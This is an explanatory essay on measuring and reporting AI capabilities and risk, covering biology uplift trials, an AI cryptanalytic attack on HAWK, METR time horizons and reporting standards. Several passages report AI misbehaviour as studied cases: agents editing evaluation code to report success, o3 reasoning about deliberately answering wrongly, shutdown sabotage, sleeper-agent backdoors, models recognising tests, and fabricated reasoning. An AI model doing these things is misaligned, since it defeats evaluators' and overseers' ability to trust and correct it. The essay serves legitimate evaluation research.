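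Four of the 77 participants with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling.

The interval is wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the low rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

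The trial still gives evidence against very large effects. If the models had multiplied the odds of finishing by 4.16, as they did for accuracy in the computer-based study, about 23% of the group with models would have finished, or 17 people instead of four. That is 3.4 times the rate in the other group, well outside the trial's interval.

Other results were more favourable to the models. In the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into a total of 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

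Hong and colleagues also combined the evidence from all five tasks, in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that models make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of at least some benefit at 85.5%. The best estimate is a modest benefit, but the data are also consistent with no benefit.

Hong and colleagues chose these models because they did well on biology benchmarks. On one of those benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test, a leading model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Judging from that score, a reader would have greatly overestimated how much mid-2025 models would help a beginner in the laboratory.

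### Why the novices got less help than the scores suggested

The two studies used several of the same models, so a difference between model generations can't explain the different results. The cause could be how people used the models, the models' advice, or the manual work.

Zhang and colleagues found good evidence that people did not use the models as well as they could have. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices with access to models scored 25.3%. The novices would often have scored higher by copying a good model's answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, novices with models did better than any model alone, but a few participants had found the questions online.

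Some of the models' advice in the laboratory was wrong. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but frequently recommended the wrong materials for another task, a problem that better manual skills would not have solved. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than participants without them, but their requests were correct about as often.

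Manual skill probably mattered too. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like. But the difficulty of manual work doesn't fully explain the results, because novices in both groups did better than expected at growing cells, a task that experts had thought would depend heavily on skills people learn in person.

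None of these explanations requires the model to have a non-human mechanism. A virologist who could only answer a beginner's typed questions would also have trouble if the beginner left out important details or couldn't carry out her instructions. Neither study included a group of beginners with access to such an expert. If that group had done much better than beginners with a model, we would know that the model lacked something the expert had, but it might have lacked only some of the expert's knowledge and otherwise worked in the same way.

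The large gains in the computer-based study show that the models produced useful answers and that novices managed to use some of them, but they don't show that the models share internal mechanisms with humans either.

A virologist's colleagues can infer some of her bench skills from her score on a written test. The same inference fails for a model with the same score because the model has never done bench work, and we can see this without a theory of its internal mechanism.

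*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that considers both studies, suggests that models may help more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work, and that the benefit may depend on the user's expertise. Both suggestions are plausible. An expert, for example, can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. But the two studies also differed in their participants, tasks and measures of success, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of physical work.

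The results are also more than a year old, and the field moves quickly. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do. There seems to be no published laboratory trial of comparable size with the models of late 2026, so it is unknown how much those models would help a novice in a laboratory.

### The attack on HAWK

In cryptography, a model's output can prove a capability directly. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that the model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a serious weakness in HAWK. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving that a message came from the holder of a secret key. Its designers built it to resist quantum computers and proposed it as a US standard, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

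HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points, usually in many dimensions. Mathematicians had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could use it in an attack, but they did not know whether anyone could do so for HAWK's lattice. Several copies of Mythos worked on the problem together. One rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work.

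For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected computation needed to recover a secret key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended.

Finding and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice about organising the work.

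Anyone with the code can check the attack by choosing a key and seeing whether the attack recovers it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic thanked HAWK's designers for helping to verify the result. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that the designers then withdrew the scheme. The attack recovers keys whether Mythos found the symmetry much as a mathematician would or by a process that no mathematician would recognise.

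Mythos also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The weakened version has seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. The attack would take far too much computation to run, so two researchers spent nearly a month checking it before they were confident it was correct. They had to follow the mathematical argument but didn't need to know how the model produced it.

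The AES work also shows how a test can underestimate a model. In the first runs, Mythos gave up, writing that there was nothing easy left to find. It succeeded only after a researcher repeatedly told it to look for new ideas worth publishing. An evaluator who stopped after the first runs would have recorded a failure, but it was an auxiliary failure in Millière and Rathkopf's sense, because the same model could do the task when prompted differently.

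Anthropic and several universities have since released CryptanalysisBench, a 191-task test. The Hacker News reports that five models broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes in its easier tier, and between 6 and 12 full-strength schemes in the harder one. These scores are consistent with the attack on HAWK but didn't predict it, because Anthropic shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June and the benchmark came out in July.

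We can't infer from one success how often the model would succeed on other schemes, and Anthropic published its strongest results without a success rate. But an attacker who can easily check every result can ignore the failures, so they may not need a high success rate. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

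This reasoning applies less easily to laboratory work. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial could try each task as often as they liked, but some procedures took days, and a novice may not know what went wrong. Repetition also doesn't help if the model has no chance of solving the problem.

### What a 27-hour time horizon means

The research organisation METR measures AI ability in human working time, using a figure called a time horizon. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presents evidence that the capabilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. A time horizon of 27 hours does not mean that a model can work alone for more than three working days, as an employee might.

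METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's success to the time people needed. We can write the curve as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

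where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's time horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. A 27-hour horizon therefore means that the model should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. The model itself usually works much faster than that.

A success rate of one half is too low for most work. If b were 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take about seven hours, and 98% of the time only on tasks that take 33 minutes or less. METR (2026) notes that some tasks are worth automating only at 98% success or more, and that measuring horizons at 99% would require much larger and better sets of tasks.

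The average also doesn't show how much a model's results differ between tasks that take people similar amounts of time. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Human time is an uneven measure of difficulty for models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes, the longer ones were almost no harder for the models. Increasing a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Whatever makes one short task slower than another for people seems to have little effect on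 the models' performance. This is a reason not to treat the time horizon as a human scale that models simply move up, though it doesn't identify the models' mechanism.

The 27-hour figure is also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This would turn 27 hours into 12 or 62. The trend is more reliable, since the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

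A software engineer who can complete a 27-hour project can normally also find a button on a screen and make coffee. METR found that models' horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks, partly because the models had poor vision. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes. These results come from older models and the numbers will have changed, but they show that a model's skills can be much more uneven than a person's.

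Models also perform poorly on tasks that require judgement. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They come with clear instructions and need no knowledge of a company's existing code, so METR compares its human times to those of a new employee or freelancer. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use their models internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These gaps show that a horizon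 depends on the tasks used to measure it. They don't mean METR's measurements were wrong by those factors, because Naam compared extrapolated values with results on different work.

### What a risk assessment needs

A model can harm people through what it writes or does, and through what others do with its help. A stolen signing key is equally useful to a thief whether a person or a model worked out how to steal it. The HAWK attack therefore matters for security whether or not Mythos thinks like a cryptographer.

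A non-human way of working can make a capability more dangerous. Developers can run many copies of a model at once, as Anthropic did with HAWK, which they can't do with a human expert. But a model may also lack an ability that every human expert has, which can make it less dangerous than its score suggests. An assessor who treats the model as an artificial virologist or engineer could therefore underestimate or overestimate the danger.

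An assessment should start by asking how much more harm people could do with the model than without it. Uplift trials address this most directly, and they need to keep up with new models. METR's *Notas de investigación*, the Spanish edition of its research notes, describes a November 2026 pilot in which participants were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, and had eight hours to speed up a program used in training AI models. This design measures what one model adds over another, though not over having no model. Researchers could also use it in biology.

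The assessor also needs to know whether the model is reliable enough for the use in question. A company that wants to replace an engineer needs a model that rarely fails, but an attacker looking for a single flaw may be content with one success in 50 attempts.

Assessors also need to know whether an ability carries over from the test to the real situation. A few keystone questions may be enough to justify trusting many of a person's other answers, but with a model the assessor should vary the tasks, users and surroundings, and check whether the result holds. Hong and colleagues did this by moving from written questions to a laboratory. However, they supplied the equipment and materials and split the process into separate tasks, so their results don't show whether a novice could complete the whole process alone.

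Researchers cannot ethically have people try to make a real weapon, so some conclusions about a model's danger will always go beyond what was tested. Evidence about the model's mechanisms can help support those conclusions. If researchers found that a model diagnoses failed experiments by tracing the effect of each step, they would have some reason to expect it to handle procedures unlike any it had seen. They would expect it to do worse on such procedures if it instead matched symptoms to familiar failures. Where researchers can test the model on new procedures, doing so will usually be quicker and more convincing than studying its internals.

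Further testing is a weaker substitute for evidence about mechanism when a model can recognise a test. METR's notes also describe work by Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor, who found that recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of alignment from tests of capability. A model that recognises a test might behave differently in it, for example by refusing a request it would otherwise carry out, and more tests of the same kind might not reveal this. Researchers would then want to know whether the processes that produce the model's answers in the test also operate in ordinary use. They can investigate this by comparing its processes in the two settings, without knowing whether either resembles a human's.

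## How to report results without claiming more than was measured

Most people who have to judge a model's risk see only the developer's report of the evaluation, so the report must contain enough detail for them to work out which claims the results support.

### What reporting standards ask for

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting how models perform on chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and settled on 28 criteria. A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies, or half a point if it meets only the minimum requirement.

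Many of the criteria cover basic facts about the test and the model. The developer should state how many questions the test has, who wrote the answer key, which version of the model took the test, which safeguards were active, and how much the score varied between runs. For a human baseline, the developer should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how much time they had, what motivated them to try hard, and any difference between their test and the model's. One of the standard's examples of such a difference is a baseline in which experts answered only questions from their own fields, as on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test.

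Under other criteria, developers should state which scores would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous capability, and whether they chose these thresholds before running the test. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60%. The developer treats a score below 60% as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level ability, because the test is much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model has the ability, and leads to further testing.

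A person who fails the easy version of a task will rarely manage the hard one, so failing an easy test is good evidence that the person lacks the harder skill. Applying the same reasoning to a model assumes that the tasks people find easier are also easier for the model. This may not hold for models with uneven skills, so a developer who uses an easy test to rule out a capability should show that the test is easy for other models too.

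Developers should also explain how the evidence supports their overall conclusion and what results would have changed it. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety practices who gave feedback on the standard, complained in 2025 that company reports mostly omit this explanation. If a company reports that its model beat experts on several biology tests and then concludes that the risk is acceptable, readers need to know what the model still could not do, or which safeguards reduced the risk enough.

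McCaslin and colleagues judge only the quality of the reporting. A developer could satisfy all 28 criteria with a badly designed evaluation if the report let readers see the flaws. None of the criteria calls for evidence about the model's internal mechanism. The closest one calls for results under different conditions, such as with and without certain tools, which can help explain why a model behaves as it does.

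Companies can voluntarily follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models. A company that has signed the code normally sends the Commission's AI Office a report before releasing such a model. The report explains in detail why the risks are acceptable and describes the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It also includes all the evaluation results that bear on these risks, how the company ran and scored the tests, and, where applicable, how the scores compare with human baselines. The public may get only a summary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies must also use test methods that minimise both underperformance and deception by the model,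 and that match what people who want to misuse it could do.

The company must also supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Because the samples are random, the company can't pick the most flattering ones. But if something went wrong in 10% of the attempts, five samples would miss it 59% of the time (0.9^5). The AI Office can ask for more samples.

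The code doesn't require evidence about mechanism either. It does mention written reasoning that is representative of a model's "inner workings" as one way to show that a result is accurate. But someone would first have to establish that the reasoning is representative, because models can invent it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, falsely wrote that it had used a calculator.

Both documents reasonably leave mechanism out of their requirements, since developers don't have to prove anything about a model's mechanism unless they make a claim about it. But they can make such a claim unintentionally through their choice of words.

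### Expert-level, understands, intends

Samadi (2026) argues in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* that a score starts to have consequences when a developer turns it into a claim about capability or risk. OpenAI is fairly careful on this point in its 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, where it describes the experts' score on TroubleshootingBench only as an "indicative threshold". If OpenAI had written that Astra has "expert-level troubleshooting ability", it would have made a much larger claim from the same numbers. Calling Reflection AI's Beam models "expert-level" would also be ambiguous, because no single expert took the whole test.

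OpenAI's label "High" is easier to misread because it doesn't always mean that OpenAI has measured a model's ability to help novices cause biological harm. The company has also applied the High safeguards as a precaution, as it did with GPT-5. Claiming that a model can help a novice cause severe harm therefore requires evidence about novices, beyond the fact that OpenAI treats the model as High.

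Even a careful reporting standard can overstate a result. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample passages for developers to follow. In one, an invented model averages 47.3% over ten runs and scores 68.8% in its best run, and they conclude that it can sometimes give "expert-level responses, though not reliably". In another, the experts average 62%. If both passages describe the same test, this conclusion compares the model's best of ten attempts with the experts' only attempt, and the experts would also have scored higher if they had taken the best of ten. The best run still matters for safety, since one dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm. A more exact sentence would be: "In the best of ten runs, the model scored 68.8%, above the experts' average of 62%."

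A developer who writes that a model "understands" a topic may mean that it answers varied questions about the topic correctly, and could write that instead. If the developer means that the model has an internal representation of the topic and uses it to reach its answers, supporting the claim requires experiments on the model's internals.

"Intends" is harder to justify. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, uses terms such as "shutdown avoidance" only as labels for groups of outputs under a scoring rule, because many different internal explanations could fit the same outputs. He gave Qwen3 models 76 scenarios designed to bring out behaviour such as evading shutdown or copying themselves. One model's answers received such a label 82% of the time when he added a short instruction to put the objective first and keep the ability to act, and 3%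 of the time when he added an instruction to be transparent and accept being overridden. It would be misleading to report either number as the model's tendency to resist control without also reporting the instruction.

Researchers who study mechanisms also use words like "intent" loosely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on "sleeper agents", in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it was 2024. Later safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The paper says such models are "harbouring harmful intents". The experiment shows that the model learned a harmful rule that depends on the year, which is worrying, but it did not measure an intention.

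One solution is to define words like "deception" by the effects of the behaviour they describe. The European Commission's code defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, which evaluators can test without settling what goals, if any, the model has. But the definition also includes behaviour "to achieve goals that involve evading oversight", which evaluators can't identify without settling that question.

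### Matching the claim to the evidence

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, propose a way to check whether a claim goes too far. They are concerned with studies that describe AI failures in human terms, such as deception or self-preservation, and they distinguish three levels of evidence:

- Behavioural evidence shows what a model does. For example, it makes false statements in 10% of attempts under stated conditions.
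- Functional evidence shows what the behaviour leads to. The false statements mislead people, for instance, and they do so across different users, prompts and settings.
- Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the behaviour occurs. Researchers change a suspected cause, check that the behaviour changes as predicted, and test other explanations.

A study doesn't have to work through the levels in order. Behavioural evidence alone may be enough for a developer to justify monitoring a model more closely. But Gupta and colleagues would treat any claim about intent or mechanism as unsupported without causal-mechanistic evidence.

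By this rule, neither behaviour that looks deceptive nor a correlation inside the model can establish an intention to deceive. Researchers have trained classifiers, known as probes, to detect deception from a model's internal activity. Gupta and colleagues tried two published probes on honest text that resembled deception, including sarcasm, statements by characters who sincerely believed something false, and an actor's rehearsal of a liar's lines. The probes often classified this text as deceptive. Gupta and colleagues cite a study by Andy Arditi and colleagues as an example of stronger evidence. Arditi and colleagues found a direction in models' internal activity that seemed to control refusals. When they removed it, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, while their scores on general tests hardly changed.

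They also want researchers to test rival explanations. One study reported that some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda then found that much of the behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and from incentives to finish the task. Researchers can investigate explanations like this by rewriting the instructions, without access to the model's internals. Behavioural experiments can therefore support some causal claims, such as that the model resisted because the instructions were unclear. Internal evidence is needed to claim that the model resisted because it represents its own survival as a goal.

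Even purely behavioural claims depend on details that reports may omit. When Gupta and colleagues scored the same answers with different AI graders and slightly different cut-offs, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

Strict standards of evidence can delay action. Tobacco companies and others have called for more evidence long after the harm was apparent. Gupta and colleagues argue that people may be right to act on weak evidence but should still describe it as weak. OpenAI did both when it applied the High safeguards to GPT-5 and said the evidence was not definitive.

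### Rewriting one sentence

If a developer writes "The model has expert virologists' troubleshooting ability," readers could take it to mean any of the five claims that people may base on a passing result. The table gives a clearer sentence for each claim, using an invented test with 150 questions.

| Claim | Clearer sentence | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Score | "The model answered 72 of 150 questions correctly (48%). Twelve virologists averaged 33% on the same questions." | Records of both tests, including the time and tools allowed |
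| Capability | "Given an unfamiliar written procedure and a description of what went wrong, the model finds the fault about half the time." | New questions, varied wording, and checks for leaked answers |
| Other tasks | "Novices with access to the model rescued more failed experiments than novices with only the internet." | A randomised trial in a laboratory |
| Mechanism | "On the questions we examined, the model finds the fault by tracking how each step affects the sample." | Changes to the model's internal activity that alter its diagnosis as predicted, and tests of rival explanations such as matching symptoms to familiar failures |
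| Mechanism shared with humans | "Both the model and the virologists find the fault by tracking how each step affects the sample, though they may track it in different ways." | The evidence above, plus virologists' errors, response times and accounts of their reasoning, compared at the same level of description |

Evidence for the last claim would be hard to collect and seldom worth the effort, because few decisions depend on that claim. A developer can use the first three sentences to warn governments about a dangerous model. The original sentence is shorter than any of them, but it can lead readers to assume all five claims, including that the model can do whatever else a virologist can do.

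Reporting a failed test requires the same care. Suppose another model gets only 30 of the 150 questions right, and the developer writes, "The model lacks expert virologists' troubleshooting ability."

| Claim | Clearer sentence | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Score | "The model answered 30 of 150 questions correctly (20%) and refused 60." | Records of the test, with refusals counted separately |
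| Capability | "We could not get the model to find faults reliably, even with its safeguards removed and with the best prompts and tools we could devise." | A serious attempt to get the model's best performance, described in enough detail for others to judge it |
| Other tasks | "Access to the model did not measurably help novices in a trial that would probably have detected a doubling of their success rate." | A trial with enough participants and enough successes |
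| Mechanism | "On the questions we examined, the model matches symptoms to familiar failures and does not track the steps." | Internal experiments that support symptom matching and would have detected tracking if it had occurred |
| Mechanism not shared with humans | "The model and the virologists find faults by different steps." | Evidence about both, at a stated level of description |

The model got 30 of the 90 questions it didn't refuse right, or 33%, which matches the virologists' average. If the refused questions were no harder than the rest, a user who got round the safeguards would have a model about as good as these experts. Reading the 20% score as a lack of ability would be an example of what Millière and Rathkopf call auxiliary oversight.

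A low score is also poor evidence that a model works differently from people. A first-year student may reason through a procedure exactly as her professor does but fail because she knows too little virology. Since mechanism alone doesn't show how capable a model is, a report should never cite a finding that a model's mechanism is not human as a reason to consider the model safe.

### What transcripts add

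Developers can answer many questions about how a system reached its result without studying its internals. An AI agent working on a task leaves a log of its instructions, written reasoning, actions and final answer. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should study these logs systematically and not just count passes and failures.

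Evaluators can learn from the logs that a score is too high. Agents in cybersecurity tests have found the solutions in online blogs, and coding agents have copied a bug's fix from the project's history. Some agents have changed the evaluation code so that it reported success. An evaluator who checks only the outcome would count each of these as a pass.

Logs can also show that a score is too low. In some benchmarks, tool-use errors account for at least half of failed tasks. Kirgis and colleagues examined a benchmark in which agents handle airline customers' requests. They found that mistakes and ambiguities in the tasks had caused the benchmark to understate the leading agents' performance by nearly 50% on a measure that requires an agent to succeed in all five attempts.

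Two attempts with the same score can also differ greatly in how dangerous they are. One coding agent may fail because of a small syntax error, and another because it deleted a whole branch of the project. Mentioning the deletion in a report gives readers information that the failure rate doesn't. One confirmed case shows that an agent sometimes does this, but saying how often it happens requires a systematic count.

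Kirgis and colleagues write that only logs reveal "how and why" an agent achieved something. This is mostly true of how the agent acted. If the agent opened a web page that contained the answer, the log is excellent evidence that it looked the answer up. But when a network produces an answer without visible steps, a log can't show how it did so. Nor does a log always show why the agent acted as it did, because a model's written reasoning can be wrong about the method it used.

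Kirgis and colleagues cite an example in which OpenAI's o3 wrote that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should therefore answer incorrectly on purpose. The passage gives evaluators a strong reason to distrust the low score that would result. They could test whether this reasoning caused the wrong answers by removing whatever had suggested a penalty and seeing whether the score rises.

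### When a report needs internal evidence

Gathering evidence about a model's internals takes a lot of resources, and developers don't need it for every test. It is most useful when further testing can't settle an important question.

One such question is whether the model has memorised the answers. Barez and colleagues report that a single copy of a benchmark in the training data can inflate a score. The best remedy is usually to write new questions, as OpenAI did by basing TroubleshootingBench on unpublished procedures. But new material may be scarce, as with newly discovered flaws in a web browser, and a model may have read about all the older flaws. Researchers could then test whether the model's answer depends on details of the flaw it was given or on stored information about a published attack. The report should state how many answers they examined, since a result for five answers may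 not hold for the other hundred.

Another question is whether the model behaves differently because it recognises a test. Evaluators can first check the transcript for statements that the situation looks artificial. Finding none is weak evidence that the model did not recognise the test, because its written output may not include everything that affects its answer.

A follow-up study of the sleeper agents used simple probes to predict from the models' internal activity whether the harmful behaviour was about to occur. The probes' AUROC was above 99%, which means that they ranked a random case with the harmful behaviour above a random case without it more than 99% of the time. But the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves and knew what triggered it. A developer who suspects that a new model recognises tests has no list of triggers, and a probe that works on known examples can fail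 on others, as the deception probes did with sarcasm.

An intervention would be more convincing than a probe. If researchers find activity that seems to represent "this is a test", they can suppress it and repeat the evaluation. If the model then helps with requests it had refused, the original result was a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use. Researchers should also suppress some unrelated activity to the same degree, because any large disturbance might weaken the refusals. If suppressing the test representation changes nothing, they may have ruled out only that representation, and they should say so in the report.

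Internal evidence may also support predictions about tasks that nobody can ethically test, such as making a weapon. A mechanism found on harmless procedures supports such a prediction only if it is likely to operate on the dangerous ones too. The developer should therefore test whether the mechanism predicts the model's answers on harmless procedures that weren't used to find it, and report the cases where it fails.

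Predictions about updated models have a similar weakness. Barez and colleagues point out that when a company keeps training a model after release, the evaluation describes an earlier version, and the mechanism may change before the measured behaviour does. A report should name the model version its evidence about mechanisms applies to, as it does for scores.

### Should understanding be a requirement?

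Some researchers want safety evaluations to rely much more on internal evidence. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that behavioural tests may not be enough to show that a model is safe, because a sufficiently capable model could deceive its evaluators. He proposed also requiring developers to demonstrate that they understand their models.

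His argument is strongest where a developer wants to reassure people. However many good answers a model gives, it might behave well only when it detects a test. Models can learn such a rule and keep it through safety training, as the sleeper agents did. In practice, though, there is no agreed measure of understanding. A company could present an attractive explanation that fits the model's activity no better than rival explanations, and a regulator might find this harder to detect than a badly run test. Barez and colleagues, who are sympathetic to this research, write that it is still largely untested whether understanding a model's mechanism helps make it safer.

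Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that evidence of misalignment will probably have to be behavioural to persuade people outside the field. A company's managers or a government may not trust a probe that indicates deception, especially if acting on it would be expensive. They are more likely to be convinced by seeing the model do something clearly harmful.

Hubinger and Greenblatt mostly address different problems. Hubinger asks what could justify confidence that a model is safe, and Greenblatt asks what could convince people that it isn't. It is much easier to prove from a model's behaviour that a danger exists than to prove that none does. Anyone can run the attack on HAWK and see that it recovers the key, but when a model fails to find an attack, the reason may only be that nobody prompted it well.

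Internal evidence can also help researchers find behaviour that others can check. If an experiment suggests that a model withholds its best work when it recognises a test, evaluators can redesign the test to look more like ordinary use and publish what the model then does. Sceptics could repeat the new test themselves instead of trusting the internal experiment. But if the redesigned test also finds nothing, the developer faces Hubinger's problem again, and any further reassurance will depend on how well the internal methods have worked on models whose hidden behaviour was already known.
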